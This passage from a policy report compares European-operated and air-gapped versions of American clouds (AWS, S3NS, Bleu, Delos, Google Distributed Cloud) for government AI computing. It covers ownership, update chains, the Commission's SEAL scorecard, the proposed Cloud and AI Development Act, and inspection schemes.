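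The commercial argument also assumes that Washington weighs losses much as a company would. When Milward told the British committee that there was little reason to cut off an ally, its chairman replied that the Americans had been "threatening to invade Greenland", which belongs to Denmark, another ally. A president could also benefit from the power to cut off service without using it, because a government negotiating over tariffs may give way sooner if its tax system runs on an American cloud.

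Even an unlikely interruption can justify some preparation. If the chance of a serious one were 1% a year, it would be nearly 10% over a ten-year contract. The ministry might sensibly pay for a small independent system to answer doctors' urgent questions, and accept the risk for its staff newsletter.

### Promises to resist

Microsoft promises in its contracts to challenge demands for customers' data in court. De Bilbao said Microsoft had won a case in an American federal court over a FISA order. Milward told the British MPs that the company was willing to defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end".

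A provider's promise to challenge orders in court protects the customer better against disclosure than against a shutdown. The data can usually stay where it is while a court considers a challenge to a disclosure order, and even an unsuccessful challenge may give the customer time to move the data if the provider is allowed to warn it. An order to stop service can do its damage on the first day. To keep the customer's chips running legally, the provider would need a judge to suspend the order almost immediately, and judges tend to be cautious about overruling the government on national security. Without a suspension, the provider could keep the chips running only by breaking the law and exposing its managers to penalties while the case continued.

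Anthropic's experience suggests that a provider may do better by negotiating. It got its models back in 19 days, which is quick compared with litigation. But the provider also has its own interests to protect in a negotiation, and the customer may not be included.

AWS told the French inquiry that it would give customers of its European Sovereign Cloud twelve months' notice before ending any part of the service. That notice would help customers if AWS chose to leave the business, but not if an American order took effect the same day. AWS also says it keeps a copy of the source code in Europe so that the cloud could run if the continent lost its connection to the rest of the world. An order to the parent company, which still owns the business, would be harder to survive than a technical disconnection.

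Google has promised to give customers access to its code if its service is interrupted, so that those with enough engineers can keep the service running. Its representative admitted that this wouldn't be simple. An order that forbids Google to serve a ministry might also forbid it to hand over the code, so the ministry would need a working copy beforehand, along with staff who have practised using it and machines that will accept their commands.

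Microsoft says it is developing continuity arrangements with European partners, and both it and Google already license their technology to locally run clouds. A local partner helps most if it has the software, the administrator rights and a stock of spare parts before any order arrives. If it has to ask the American company to provide them in an emergency, the order may reach the company first. The ministry could test whether the site can run without its provider by disconnecting the two for a weekend and checking whether doctors still get their answers.

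## Europe: American cloud software under local operation

European governments can now buy cloud services designed to keep running without help from the United States. Amazon owns one of them, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, but staffs and governs it in Europe. Three others, S3NS, Bleu and Delos, belong mostly or entirely to European companies, which run Google's or Microsoft's software under licence. The US government can still give orders to Amazon, and the other three services need a steady supply of American software.

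### Who owns the four clouds

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg on 15 January 2026 and is physically and logically separate from other AWS Regions, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026). A German company is the parent of the three subsidiaries behind the cloud, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Of the parent company's two managing directors, Stéphane Israël also leads AWS's sovereignty work worldwide, and Stefan Hoechbauer also heads AWS's sales in Germany and Central Europe.

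Amazon employs three of the five members of the European cloud's advisory board. All five are EU citizens and residents, and AWS says they have a legal duty to act in the cloud's best interest. That duty could put the three employees in conflict with their employer if the US government ordered Amazon to do something that harmed the cloud.

S3NS is a joint venture between Google and the French defence company Thales, which owns most of it. France's SecNumCloud standard limits a single non-EU owner to 24% of a cloud company and all non-EU owners together to 39%, according to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*. The AWS cloud therefore can't qualify while Amazon owns it. S3NS qualified in December 2025. It had to meet 276 requirements, according to Patience's *S3NS & Sovereignty* (2026).

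The French companies Capgemini and Orange each own half of Bleu, and Microsoft licenses its Azure technology to them, according to the European Commission, which reviewed the venture under merger rules. Microsoft owns no part of Bleu. Delos belongs to the German software company SAP and sells Microsoft's services to the German public sector.

| Cloud | Owner | Progress | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
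| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Open since January 2026; can't meet SecNumCloud's ownership limits | Open-weight Gemma 4 models since September 2026 |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as a minority owner | SecNumCloud qualification since December 2025 | Google's Vertex AI platform planned from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Bleu | Capgemini and Orange | Still seeking SecNumCloud qualification in late 2025, with approval due by mid-2026 | Unclear |
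| Delos | SAP | Pilots with public bodies in 2026 | Unclear |

The AWS cloud's AI service would suit a ministry that only needs answers from an existing model. *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) reports that requests to Gemma stay in Brandenburg and that AWS says its staff can't see them. But hosting a few finished models takes far fewer chips than training new ones. It is unclear how many AI chips any of the four clouds could give one customer, so a ministry that wants 1,000 chips should get a quantity and a delivery date in writing before it compares the legal protections.

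### Who performs each task

| Task | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS, Bleu and Delos |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | AWS staff who live in the EU | The European operator, using Google's or Microsoft's software |
| Scaling | AWS, which decides how much hardware to install | The European operator, using hardware that the American software supports |
| Monitoring | AWS staff in the EU | The European operator |
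| Holding encryption keys | The customer, if it manages its own | The customer, if it manages its own |
| Updates | AWS writes and installs them | Google or Microsoft writes them; the European operator checks and installs them |
| Answering legal orders | AWS's German company under German and EU law, and its parent under American law | The European operator under its own country's law; Google or Microsoft under American law, for whatever it still holds or supplies |

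The designs differ most on usage data. AWS keeps its customers' metadata, such as their permissions and settings, in the EU. But the staff who monitor the machines work for an American company, so the CLOUD Act still applies to their records. According to Google Cloud, when a partner operates Google's software, the partner bills the customer, whose usage doesn't appear in Google's console. The partner would therefore see a rise in an intelligence service's usage, but Google apparently would not. If the partner's licence fee rises with use, though, Google could still learn the total for all the partner's customers.

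This arrangement is close to what a secretive customer needs, because a local operator controls both the control plane and the logs. It is worse for the US government, whose officials would have to ask a French company how much computing a French ministry does. The French company, not an American provider, would also do the customer checks that the November 2026 export rule requires.

Germany goes further with Delos. The country's cybersecurity agency monitors and controls outgoing telemetry, the readings that software sends back to its developer, according to *Delos Cloud*, an entry in european.cloud's directory of European providers. Telemetry can easily leak usage data from a locally run service, so someone has to monitor it even if the contract forbids such leaks.

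### How an update reaches a French server

Suppose Google's engineers find a flaw in the hypervisor that would let one customer read another's memory. S3NS runs the same software, so it needs the fix too. Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)* reports that every update goes through a staging process that Thales controls. The process would probably go something like this:

1. Google's engineers write the fix, test it and install it in Google's own data centres.
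2. Google sends the new version to S3NS, which holds it on machines that have no customers' work on them.
3. S3NS checks that the package really came from Google, tests it with its own services and watches for unexpected attempts to connect to the outside.
4. S3NS installs the update on a few servers, waits for problems, and then installs it on the rest.

S3NS can refuse an update at the third step, so Google can't simply send a command that shuts down the hospital system. This transfers real control from Google to S3NS. But the check is better at catching crude tampering than subtle tampering, because the software is enormous and a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary mistake.

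Checking also delays security fixes. Once Google has fixed its own machines, attackers may work out what the flaw was. If S3NS tests the fix for ten days, its customers are exposed for those ten days, but installing it on the first day would leave little time to inspect it.

If the US government forbade Google to send S3NS any more updates, at first the ministry's chips would keep running, its staff could still log in, and S3NS could still allocate machines. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* describes this situation, in which the service continues but no longer gets updates or security patches. european.cloud likewise lists Delos as able to work without updates in a crisis.

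Without Google's updates, S3NS would become less secure each month. If Google fixed five serious flaws a month, S3NS would have 30 unpatched flaws after six months, and attackers could learn about each one from the fixes Google gave everyone else. S3NS could disconnect the most exposed services from the internet or switch off the features with known flaws. It could also write some patches itself if it had the source code and engineers who knew it well. The old software might lack drivers for replacement servers and might not run newer AI models. Auditors would presumably question whether an unpatched cloud still deserved its security qualification.

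A licensed cloud gives a ministry months to leave, whereas a direct order to the provider might give it only hours. Months are enough to move hospital records to another supplier if the ministry has already chosen one and practised the move.

AWS designed its European cloud to run "indefinitely" if cut off from the rest of the world, according to Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*. Its engineers in Europe have the source code and could probably maintain the software longer than S3NS's engineers could, but an order to Amazon might forbid them to do so. S3NS could probably continue legally, but it might lack the expertise to maintain the software.

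### The Commission's scorecard

The European Commission tried to quantify such differences in its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which it wrote for its own purchase of cloud services. The framework divides sovereignty into eight objectives and assesses each offer in two ways.

One is an assurance level, known as a SEAL, for each objective:

- SEAL-0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law
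- SEAL-1: EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce
- SEAL-2: EU law applies and authorities can enforce it, but the service has important dependencies outside the EU
- SEAL-3: outsiders have only marginal control
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical dependency on anyone else

An offer's overall level is the lowest it gets on any objective, and the buyer rejects offers below a minimum. The other measure, a score out of 100, ranks the offers that remain. For each objective, the evaluator divides the points an offer earned by the maximum, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the eight figures:

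score = sum of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Suppose the health ministry is in an EU country, and a European-owned company offers to run its 1,000 chips with American software. The example below uses the Commission's weights and invented results.

| Objective | What it mainly covers | Weight | Share of points earned | Contribution | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Ownership, financing and decision-making | 15 | 70% | 10.5 | 2 |
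| Legal | Exposure to foreign law | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Data and AI | Keys, location of data, control of models | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Operational | Whether Europeans can run the service alone | 15 | 60% | 9 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20 | 30% | 6 | 2 |
| Technology | Open standards and open code | 15 | 40% | 6 | 2 |
| Security and compliance | Logs, patches and audits | 10 | 90% | 9 | 3 |
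| Environmental | Energy use and recycling | 5 | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 100 | | 60.5 | 2 |

This offer would pass a SEAL-2 minimum. If it had earned every point on the other seven objectives but only SEAL-1 on its supply chain, it would have been disqualified despite scoring 86. The rule is sensible because a good recycling policy can't make up for a foreign company's power to stop the service.

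The score is less useful. Legal exposure counts for only 10% of it, though the Commission explains that its tender already had other legal safeguards. A ministry that copied this weighting without those safeguards would give too little importance to whose law binds the operator. The published factors also include control over logs and records of who opened the data, but none directly covers whether the provider can see how much computing a customer does.

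The assessments also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. The Commission admits that its staff had to put a lot of effort into checking bidders' declarations. An unofficial assessment of Bleu by Abilian, a French software company, shows how much judgement is involved. Abilian gave Bleu full marks for contracting only under EU law, but three-quarters of the points and SEAL-2 for protection from foreign law, partly because Bleu didn't yet have its French qualification.

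### What the Commission bought

The European Commission set SEAL-2 as its minimum and chose four groups of suppliers in April 2026 (*Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement*, 2026). Three of them develop their own technology and reached SEAL-3: Germany's STACKIT, France's Scaleway, and a group that includes the French company OVHcloud. The fourth, led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, uses S3NS and reached SEAL-2.

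The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) describes the Proximus award as a sign that foreign technology can count as sovereign if Europeans govern it strictly enough. The result also shows that the Commission thinks such governance has limits, since the licensed cloud was the only winner below SEAL-3.

The Commission says that non-EU companies can't block any of the winners. For the Proximus group, this can only mean that nobody outside the EU can switch the service off at once, because the Commission accepts in its guidance that a SEAL-2 service may stop receiving patches. The Commission also calls the SEAL-3 suppliers "immune" from foreign supply chain disruption, which seems too strong for AI computing. It says in its guidance that SEAL-4 isn't realistic today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. If the United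 States stopped the supply of chips and firmware, Scaleway would be short of them too.

The contract is modest, at €180 million over six years, or an average of €30 million a year for all four groups combined. By comparison, Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in its German sovereign cloud, according to TechIntelPro's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud with €7.8B Investment*.

### The proposed EU law

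On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would apply a similar idea to governments across the EU. It borrows from France's SecNumCloud (Hogan Lovells, *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*). Public bodies in areas such as security, defence and justice would have to decide which of four assurance levels a contract needs. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) gives the requirements for each level and the Commission's estimates of how many contracts would fall under it. The last column is a rough judgement.

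| Level | Added requirement | Share of public contracts | Which clouds might qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company, possibly a foreign-owned one, hosts the data in the EU | About 70% | Probably all four |
| 2 | The provider shows that foreign governments can't get the data or switch off the service | About 20% | The licensed clouds; AWS's case is disputed |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider | Under 10% | The licensed clouds, if their software licences don't count as control |
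| 4 | No foreign control of components, and the highest EU cybersecurity certification | About 1% | Probably none of the four |

Even the lowest level could cause problems for American companies. A foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws before anyone has exploited them, and Propp warns that some American rules may conflict with that requirement.

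The main dispute is about level 2. Propp expects it to make things difficult for American providers because of the CLOUD Act and sanctions law. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think it leaves room for "sovereign" arrangements with the big American companies. AWS has a good case if regulators accept encryption and separate machines as proof, but a poor one if they ask what an American court could order Amazon to do.

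The proposal would also let a public body use a provider below the required level if it found no reasonable alternative. The Commission could lift the ban on foreign control for providers from certain "associated" countries, but only if those countries didn't make companies interrupt services, including through sanctions. The United States probably could not meet that condition under its present laws.

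Warso and Irion also object that the proposal's assessment leaves out hardware. The Commission gave the supply chain, including chips, the largest weight in its tender, but under its proposed law even a level 4 cloud could apparently run on American chips.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November. The Parliament has a draft report. The telecoms companies' association has warned against making private operators of critical services follow the same rules, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*. Industry groups from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia also want the proposal changed, so a ministry signing a ten-year contract can't assume the four levels will stay as they are.

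### Licensed software or European software

The case for licensing American software is that governments need a lot of computing now, and European companies haven't always been able to supply it. France's data protection authority and courts concluded in 2023 that only Microsoft could run the Health Data Hub, a national store of health records. If S3NS or Bleu can offer much the same technology under French control, a health ministry can get most of the capability without an American operator.

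Licensing can also spread more quickly than new software. In May 2026 Thales and Google announced a cloud in Germany that would pair with S3NS in France, so that customers could recover from a disaster in one country by using the cloud in the other. They hoped to make it generally available by the end of the year, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud* (2026). The strikes on AWS in the Gulf are a reason to have a backup in a second country.

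AWS can make a similar argument, backed by more money. In *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, Mogull (2026), an analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, calls the design "a tremendous advancement" but warns customers to understand its limits. The AWS service may well be the best option for a ministry that worries mainly about foreign staff or about data leaving the EU.

But a government that buys licensed clouds keeps paying for American software that it wants to stop depending on. European companies' share of their own cloud market has fallen to about 15%, while AWS, Microsoft and Google have more than 70%. OVHcloud estimates that it would need 15% of the continent's public procurement, closed to foreign competitors, to reach a competitive size. A supplier that writes its own software can also patch it after a break with Washington, which is the main thing S3NS can't promise. And European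 providers may be catching up in capability, since France has decided to move the Health Data Hub to a French provider after all.

European ownership does not guarantee protection from foreign orders. Canadian prosecutors have ordered OVHcloud to produce data for a criminal case, and the company acknowledges that it complies with the CLOUD Act. American courts can threaten penalties against any European supplier that does business in the United States. A wholly European supplier is still safer from a cut-off, as long as it has enough spare parts and chips.

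A harsher criticism is that "sovereignty" has become a product label that lets American companies keep their customers without changing much. Warso and Irion think the proposed law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European technology, and they worry that its levels will cap what governments may ask for. The evidence so far gives the critics some support. Amazon advertises its European cloud as "fully featured", but Dina (2026), in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*, found that the cloud's service list didn't include Quick, one of Amazon's newest AI products. Thales was still promising to add Google's main AI platform later, after S3NS already had its French qualification.

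The licensed clouds have also been late. Orange (2024) expected Bleu to qualify under SecNumCloud in 2025, but ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* put approval in the first half of 2026. SAP (2024) promised that Microsoft Office 365 and the main Azure services on Delos would be ready for evaluation in the second half of 2025. In May 2026, a Stuttgart theatre started a pilot of Office and some Azure services, according to BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks*. Delos also lists a federal employment body among its pilot customers, but it is still at an early stage for a cloud intended to support the work of the German state.

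In November 2025 Orange's business arm began moving 70% of its own IT systems to Bleu, but it planned to keep the most sensitive ones on Cloud Avenue, a cloud it runs itself (Converge Digest, *Orange Business Begins Migration of 70% of IT Infrastructure to Bleu Cloud*, 2025). Bleu hadn't yet qualified at the time, so Orange may simply have been cautious, but a ministry could reasonably divide its systems the same way.

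Price is the least certain part of the comparison. A separate cloud needs its own staff, spare machines and testing, and has fewer customers to share the cost, so it should cost more than the ordinary version. The operator of a licensed cloud presumably also has to pay Google or Microsoft. A wholly European supplier avoids the licence fee but may lack the scale that makes American clouds cheap. The ministry should ask each supplier to price the same ten days of training on 200 chips, including moving the finished model out.

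The criticism seems strongest when a company markets an American-owned service as legally independent. It is weaker against S3NS, a French-controlled company that runs the machines, sees the usage data and decides when to install updates. Before signing, a ministry could ask any of these operators how long it has run the service without new software from America, and how many patches its own engineers have written.

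## Defence ministries that run American systems offline

A defence ministry can go further than S3NS's customers by disconnecting its American cloud from the outside world. The German armed forces, Britain's Ministry of Defence and a NATO centre in Poland are buying a version of Google's cloud that has no connection to Google or the internet. Google can't switch it off remotely or see how heavily anyone uses it. But the buyers still need Google for security patches and new software. If Google stopped supplying these, the systems would probably keep running but gradually become outdated and less secure.

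### How an air-gapped cloud works

An air-gapped cloud keeps all its software and data on a government's internal network, with no cable or wireless link to the internet (Breaking Defense, 2025). It can still serve hundreds of offices over that network. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation*, the control plane is also local, and the system can be managed without ever connecting to Google.

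If a defence ministry orders 1,000 AI chips from Google, the company supplies the hardware, software and management tools, and technicians install them in a secure building. Engineers then request chips much as they would in a connected cloud, but the requests and usage records stay on the ministry's own network.

Staff have to carry new software into an offline system by hand. According to Nordot, updates for an air-gapped cloud that the German company Ionos is building for the federal government come on portable storage devices. A careful ministry would download the release on an outside machine, scan the files and carry them in on a clean drive. It would then check and test the release in stages, much as S3NS does.

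A ministry can easily replace a broken part if it has a spare. Software faults are harder to fix because Google's engineers can't log in to inspect the system. Google Cloud tells customers to remove sensitive data from logs and measurements before sharing them with its support staff. It provides a standard list of keywords to hide, but somebody has to add any secret terms, such as the code name of an operation.

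Customers expand the system by buying more racks, as at any dedicated site. Deutsche Telekom, whose subsidiary T-Systems offers to run the system for them, says they can start with four racks and add more as their work grows.

### The German armed forces' contract

In May 2025 BWI, a federally owned company that provides IT to the German armed forces, signed a framework agreement with Google's German public-sector subsidiary. Heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud* reports that BWI will set up two physically separate clouds in the armed forces' own data centres, for open and protected data. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* gives the end of 2027 as the target for starting operations. Google and BWI did not disclose the price, but heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr* describes a ten-year deal worth hundreds of millions of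 euros.

BWI also buys and runs the equipment for the armed forces' private cloud, according to marineforum, so its staff presumably hold the administrator rights. BWI's head, Frank Leidenberger, has said that the data centres have no direct connection to Google's systems and that updates are carefully checked before installation. It is unclear whether Google's technicians are allowed to enter the server halls for repairs.

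The best-documented use is running SAP software for logistics and administration. SAP's platform works only with certain clouds, and OpenStack, an open-source alternative, isn't one of them, so choosing SAP narrowed the choice of cloud. The armed forces are unlikely to replace SAP soon, since they finished moving to a newer SAP system in June 2026 (Henckel 2026, in *S/4HANA*).

AI could be added later, since Google's racks can include AI chips and run Google's own models on site, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. The number of AI chips the German clouds will contain isn't public, so the price per chip can't be calculated from the contract's value.

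Other buyers have been more explicit about AI.

| Customer | Announced or reported | Value | Who runs it | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German armed forces | May 2025 | Hundreds of millions of euros over ten years | BWI | SAP software; AI use unclear |
| British Ministry of Defence | September 2025 | £400 million | A Google team in Britain | Analysis with Google's AI tools, among other work |
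| NATO's analysis and training centre in Poland | November 2025 | "Multi-million" dollars | Unclear | Classified work, with Google's Gemini models; the centre studies the war in Ukraine |
| German intelligence services | October 2026, still a plan | At least €500 million | Unclear | Sharing information classified up to "secret" |

Under the British contract, Google is hiring a dedicated team in the UK to manage the technology, according to *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract* (Horton, 2025). SpaceWar reports that the ministry stressed the platform will not send its data to the United States. But if the US government ordered Google to stop serving the ministry, the machines would keep running while the team that manages them might have to stop work. Under a similar order, Germany's BWI would lose only outside help. The German arrangement is clearly safer in this respect, provided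 BWI can hire and keep enough people who understand the system.

Google, a partner or both can operate Google's air-gapped system, and the customer can specify the operators' citizenship and security clearances, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Requiring every administrator to be British would help protect against spying, but it wouldn't change the nationality of the company that employs them.

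### What Google gives up

When a defence ministry runs Google's system offline, Google doesn't get the live usage data that a connected control plane would send it. Only the local administrators would notice a surge in use before a military operation, and under an arrangement like Germany's, they don't work for Google.

Google also loses the ability to disable a service remotely, which Microsoft used on the Israeli defence ministry. The customer promises to follow Google's rules on acceptable use, but Google can hardly check whether it does. In Britain, Google Cloud (2025) says it is supporting the project in line with the ministry's own ethical principles for AI. Those principles may be a good standard, but the ministry would be the main judge of whether it was following them.

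Google would still have business records of how many servers it had sold, which models it had supplied and what the customer had asked its support staff. Microsoft's investigators learned a good deal from such records, but they also had up-to-date figures for storage and AI services, which Google wouldn't have for an offline system.

For the US government, an air-gapped cloud is much closer to a chip sale with a support contract than to the American-operated service that IFP recommends. The government can decide whether the machines leave the country, but after that its main leverage is the threat to stop support.

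### What the ministry gives up

A defence ministry that runs an American system offline cannot rent extra machines for a few busy weeks, so it has to buy enough for its busiest week. If it owns 1,000 chips and keeps an average of 35% of them busy, it pays for 8.76 million chip-hours a year and uses about 3.1 million. Each hour of useful work costs nearly three times as much as it would at full use. This may be acceptable for an army, since it already keeps a lot of expensive equipment idle in peacetime.

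Patches are already late when the ministry starts its own checks. Google released version 1.14.10 of the system on 20 November 2025 with an operating-system image dated 8 October, 43 days earlier, according to its release notes (Google Cloud, 2025). In an earlier case, in March 2024, the gap was 25 days, and Google Cloud (2024) told customers to upgrade every machine with each release to get the fixes. If the ministry spent 30 days testing the November release, it would be installing an image more than two months old.

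New AI models come with a similar delay, mainly because the ministry needs the owner's permission to keep a copy on its site and time to test how the model behaves. As a result, it probably has far fewer closed models to choose from than an ordinary cloud offers. Size is less of a problem, since a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on one portable drive.

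Models already installed on an air-gapped site are harder to take away. The US directive of June 2026 also cut off businesses that used Anthropic's two models through the major clouds, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out. An air-gapped copy would probably have kept working regardless of the order's terms, because nobody at Anthropic could have reached it.

The ministry also has to monitor its own network for attacks. A large provider can spot an attack on one customer and use what it learns to protect the others, but it can't monitor a network it has no link to. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness, and a ministry needs more than one kind of specialist.

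Sharing security work with big cloud providers doesn't guarantee protection either. The US Air Force's Cloud One, which combines applications for command, logistics and personnel, was breached even though it uses four commercial cloud providers, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). An air gap would make many attacks from the internet much harder, but it protects less against a dishonest employee or an infected drive.

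The cost of disconnection is hard to separate from the cost of the cloud itself. The Ionos contract is worth about €410 million, so an offline cloud can be expensive even without an American platform. The published prices cover different amounts of equipment and work, so they don't show which supplier is better value. A ministry could ask each bidder for two prices, one with a connection and one without.

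### Whether the supplier still has power over the armed forces

If armed forces come to rely on AI for intelligence and planning, whoever controls the computing could gain influence over military command. Sahoo and Shenk made a version of this argument in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (November 2026). They point out that a state can own its chips and still depend on a foreign control plane, the manufacturer's firmware or an outside identity-checking system. A state can also have reliable control over computing through a provider it doesn't own.

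Their paper is mainly about military computing that AI agents operate, and its results come from a small model worked out by hand. It offers no evidence that any army has lost control in this way. But its test of control is useful. An authority has effective control if it can:

- see accurately what the system is doing
- give an order that the system accepts as genuine
- have the order carried out in time
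- confirm the result with evidence that doesn't come only from the system itself

On a normal day, BWI should be able to do the first three without Google. The fourth is harder, because the software that reports what the machines are doing is also Google's. BWI could compare the reports with independent measurements, such as a power meter, to catch a large discrepancy.

Sahoo and Shenk also argue that the amount of computing a system uses is a poor guide to its importance. A small cluster that combines intelligence reports or checks whether orders are genuine may matter more than a huge one that trains models. This suggests that the German armed forces need non-Google backups first for the systems that would be hardest to replace in a crisis, even if those run on only a few servers.

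German politicians have raised similar worries. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat MP, compared the Google contract to the F-35, the American fighter jet that Germany is buying, which depends on the United States for maintenance, updates and electronics. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens pointed to the ICC prosecutor's lost email account. The fighter is the better comparison, because the prosecutor's account could be disabled remotely and the air gap is there to prevent that kind of shutdown.

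Google says in *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, that the air-gapped system can in principle do without updates. It probably can, in the sense that the machines would keep running. Unpatched flaws are also less dangerous on a network that outsiders can't easily reach, so BWI could probably manage without patches for longer than S3NS could.

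The supply of spare parts also limits how long a ministry can run these systems offline. If 5% of the defence ministry's 1,000 chips failed each year, a stock of 100 spares would last about two years. Without spares, about 770 chips would still be working after five years. Losing access to new hardware would therefore hurt an army slowly, unless a war destroyed many machines at once or suddenly created a need for more machines.

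Licences could be a faster threat. If the software needs a new licence key or security certificate every year, the supplier can stop it by not sending one, despite the air gap. BWI can test this by setting a spare system's clock forward several years and seeing what stops working. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) notes that a government can own a facility and still depend on its supplier's pricing. Germany will have to negotiate again when its ten years are over.

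The same dispute now involves Germany's intelligence services, which want to use Google's air-gapped system to exchange secret information (Flade and Pinkert, *Deutsche Geheimdienste setzen auf Cloud-System von Google*, 2026). mobiFlip's *Deutsche Geheimdienste setzen offenbar auf Google* (2026) reports that insiders estimate the cost at €500 million or more. The domestic intelligence service has called concerns about dependence on an American company unfounded, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman istihbarat kurumları gizli veri alışverişi için Google bulut sistemi kurmayı planlıyor*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz defended the plan in November 2026, saying he had great trust in the services.

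*Vertrauen ist kein Update* ("trust is not an update"), a 2026 German blog post, replies that isolation protects the data well but that the updates will still come from Google. It also reports that the launch, planned for early 2027, is running late because components are missing. Nobody has suggested that the delay is political.

The Pentagon's experience suggests that replacing a supplier is hard even when the supplier is domestic. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first on the military's classified networks, and in October the armed forces were reportedly still struggling to remove them from critical systems (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The government wanted to leave and had other American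 suppliers to choose from, so a European army that lost its supplier against its will would probably find the change harder.

Running the systems offline removes one serious risk, that a company or the US government could stop the armed forces' computing within hours. The armed forces still depend on American updates, parts and licences, but if those are cut off, their government has months or years to respond. Even so, a European army that wants the best models will have few other suppliers. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*.

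### Inspections instead of live monitoring

An inspection can replace live monitoring for some purposes, the easiest of which is checking that nobody has moved the chips. An inspector wouldn't need to examine all 1,000. If 50 were missing, checking 60 serial numbers chosen at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The visit would have to come at short notice, because otherwise the ministry could bring the missing chips back for the day.

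A defence ministry could periodically report its total computing use to its supplier. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that a government monitoring its own critical systems needs only a narrow channel for signed summaries, kept separate from those systems. A ministry could adapt this idea by sending its supplier a signed annual total on a drive. Giving the total as a broad range, like those IFP suggests, would hide any rise in use in the weeks before an operation, but the supplier would have to trust the ministry's counters.

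Usage totals don't reveal misuse, and an annual visit would come too late to stop it. At most, an army might accept a security-cleared inspector from its own country who tells the supplier only whether the army has kept to the agreed uses.

The supplier could still enforce such an agreement by withholding the next update until the report arrives. This would restore some of the power it lost to the air gap, but it would also leave an army's systems with known security flaws because a report was late. A reasonable compromise would be to withhold only new models and features, and to deliver security patches regardless.
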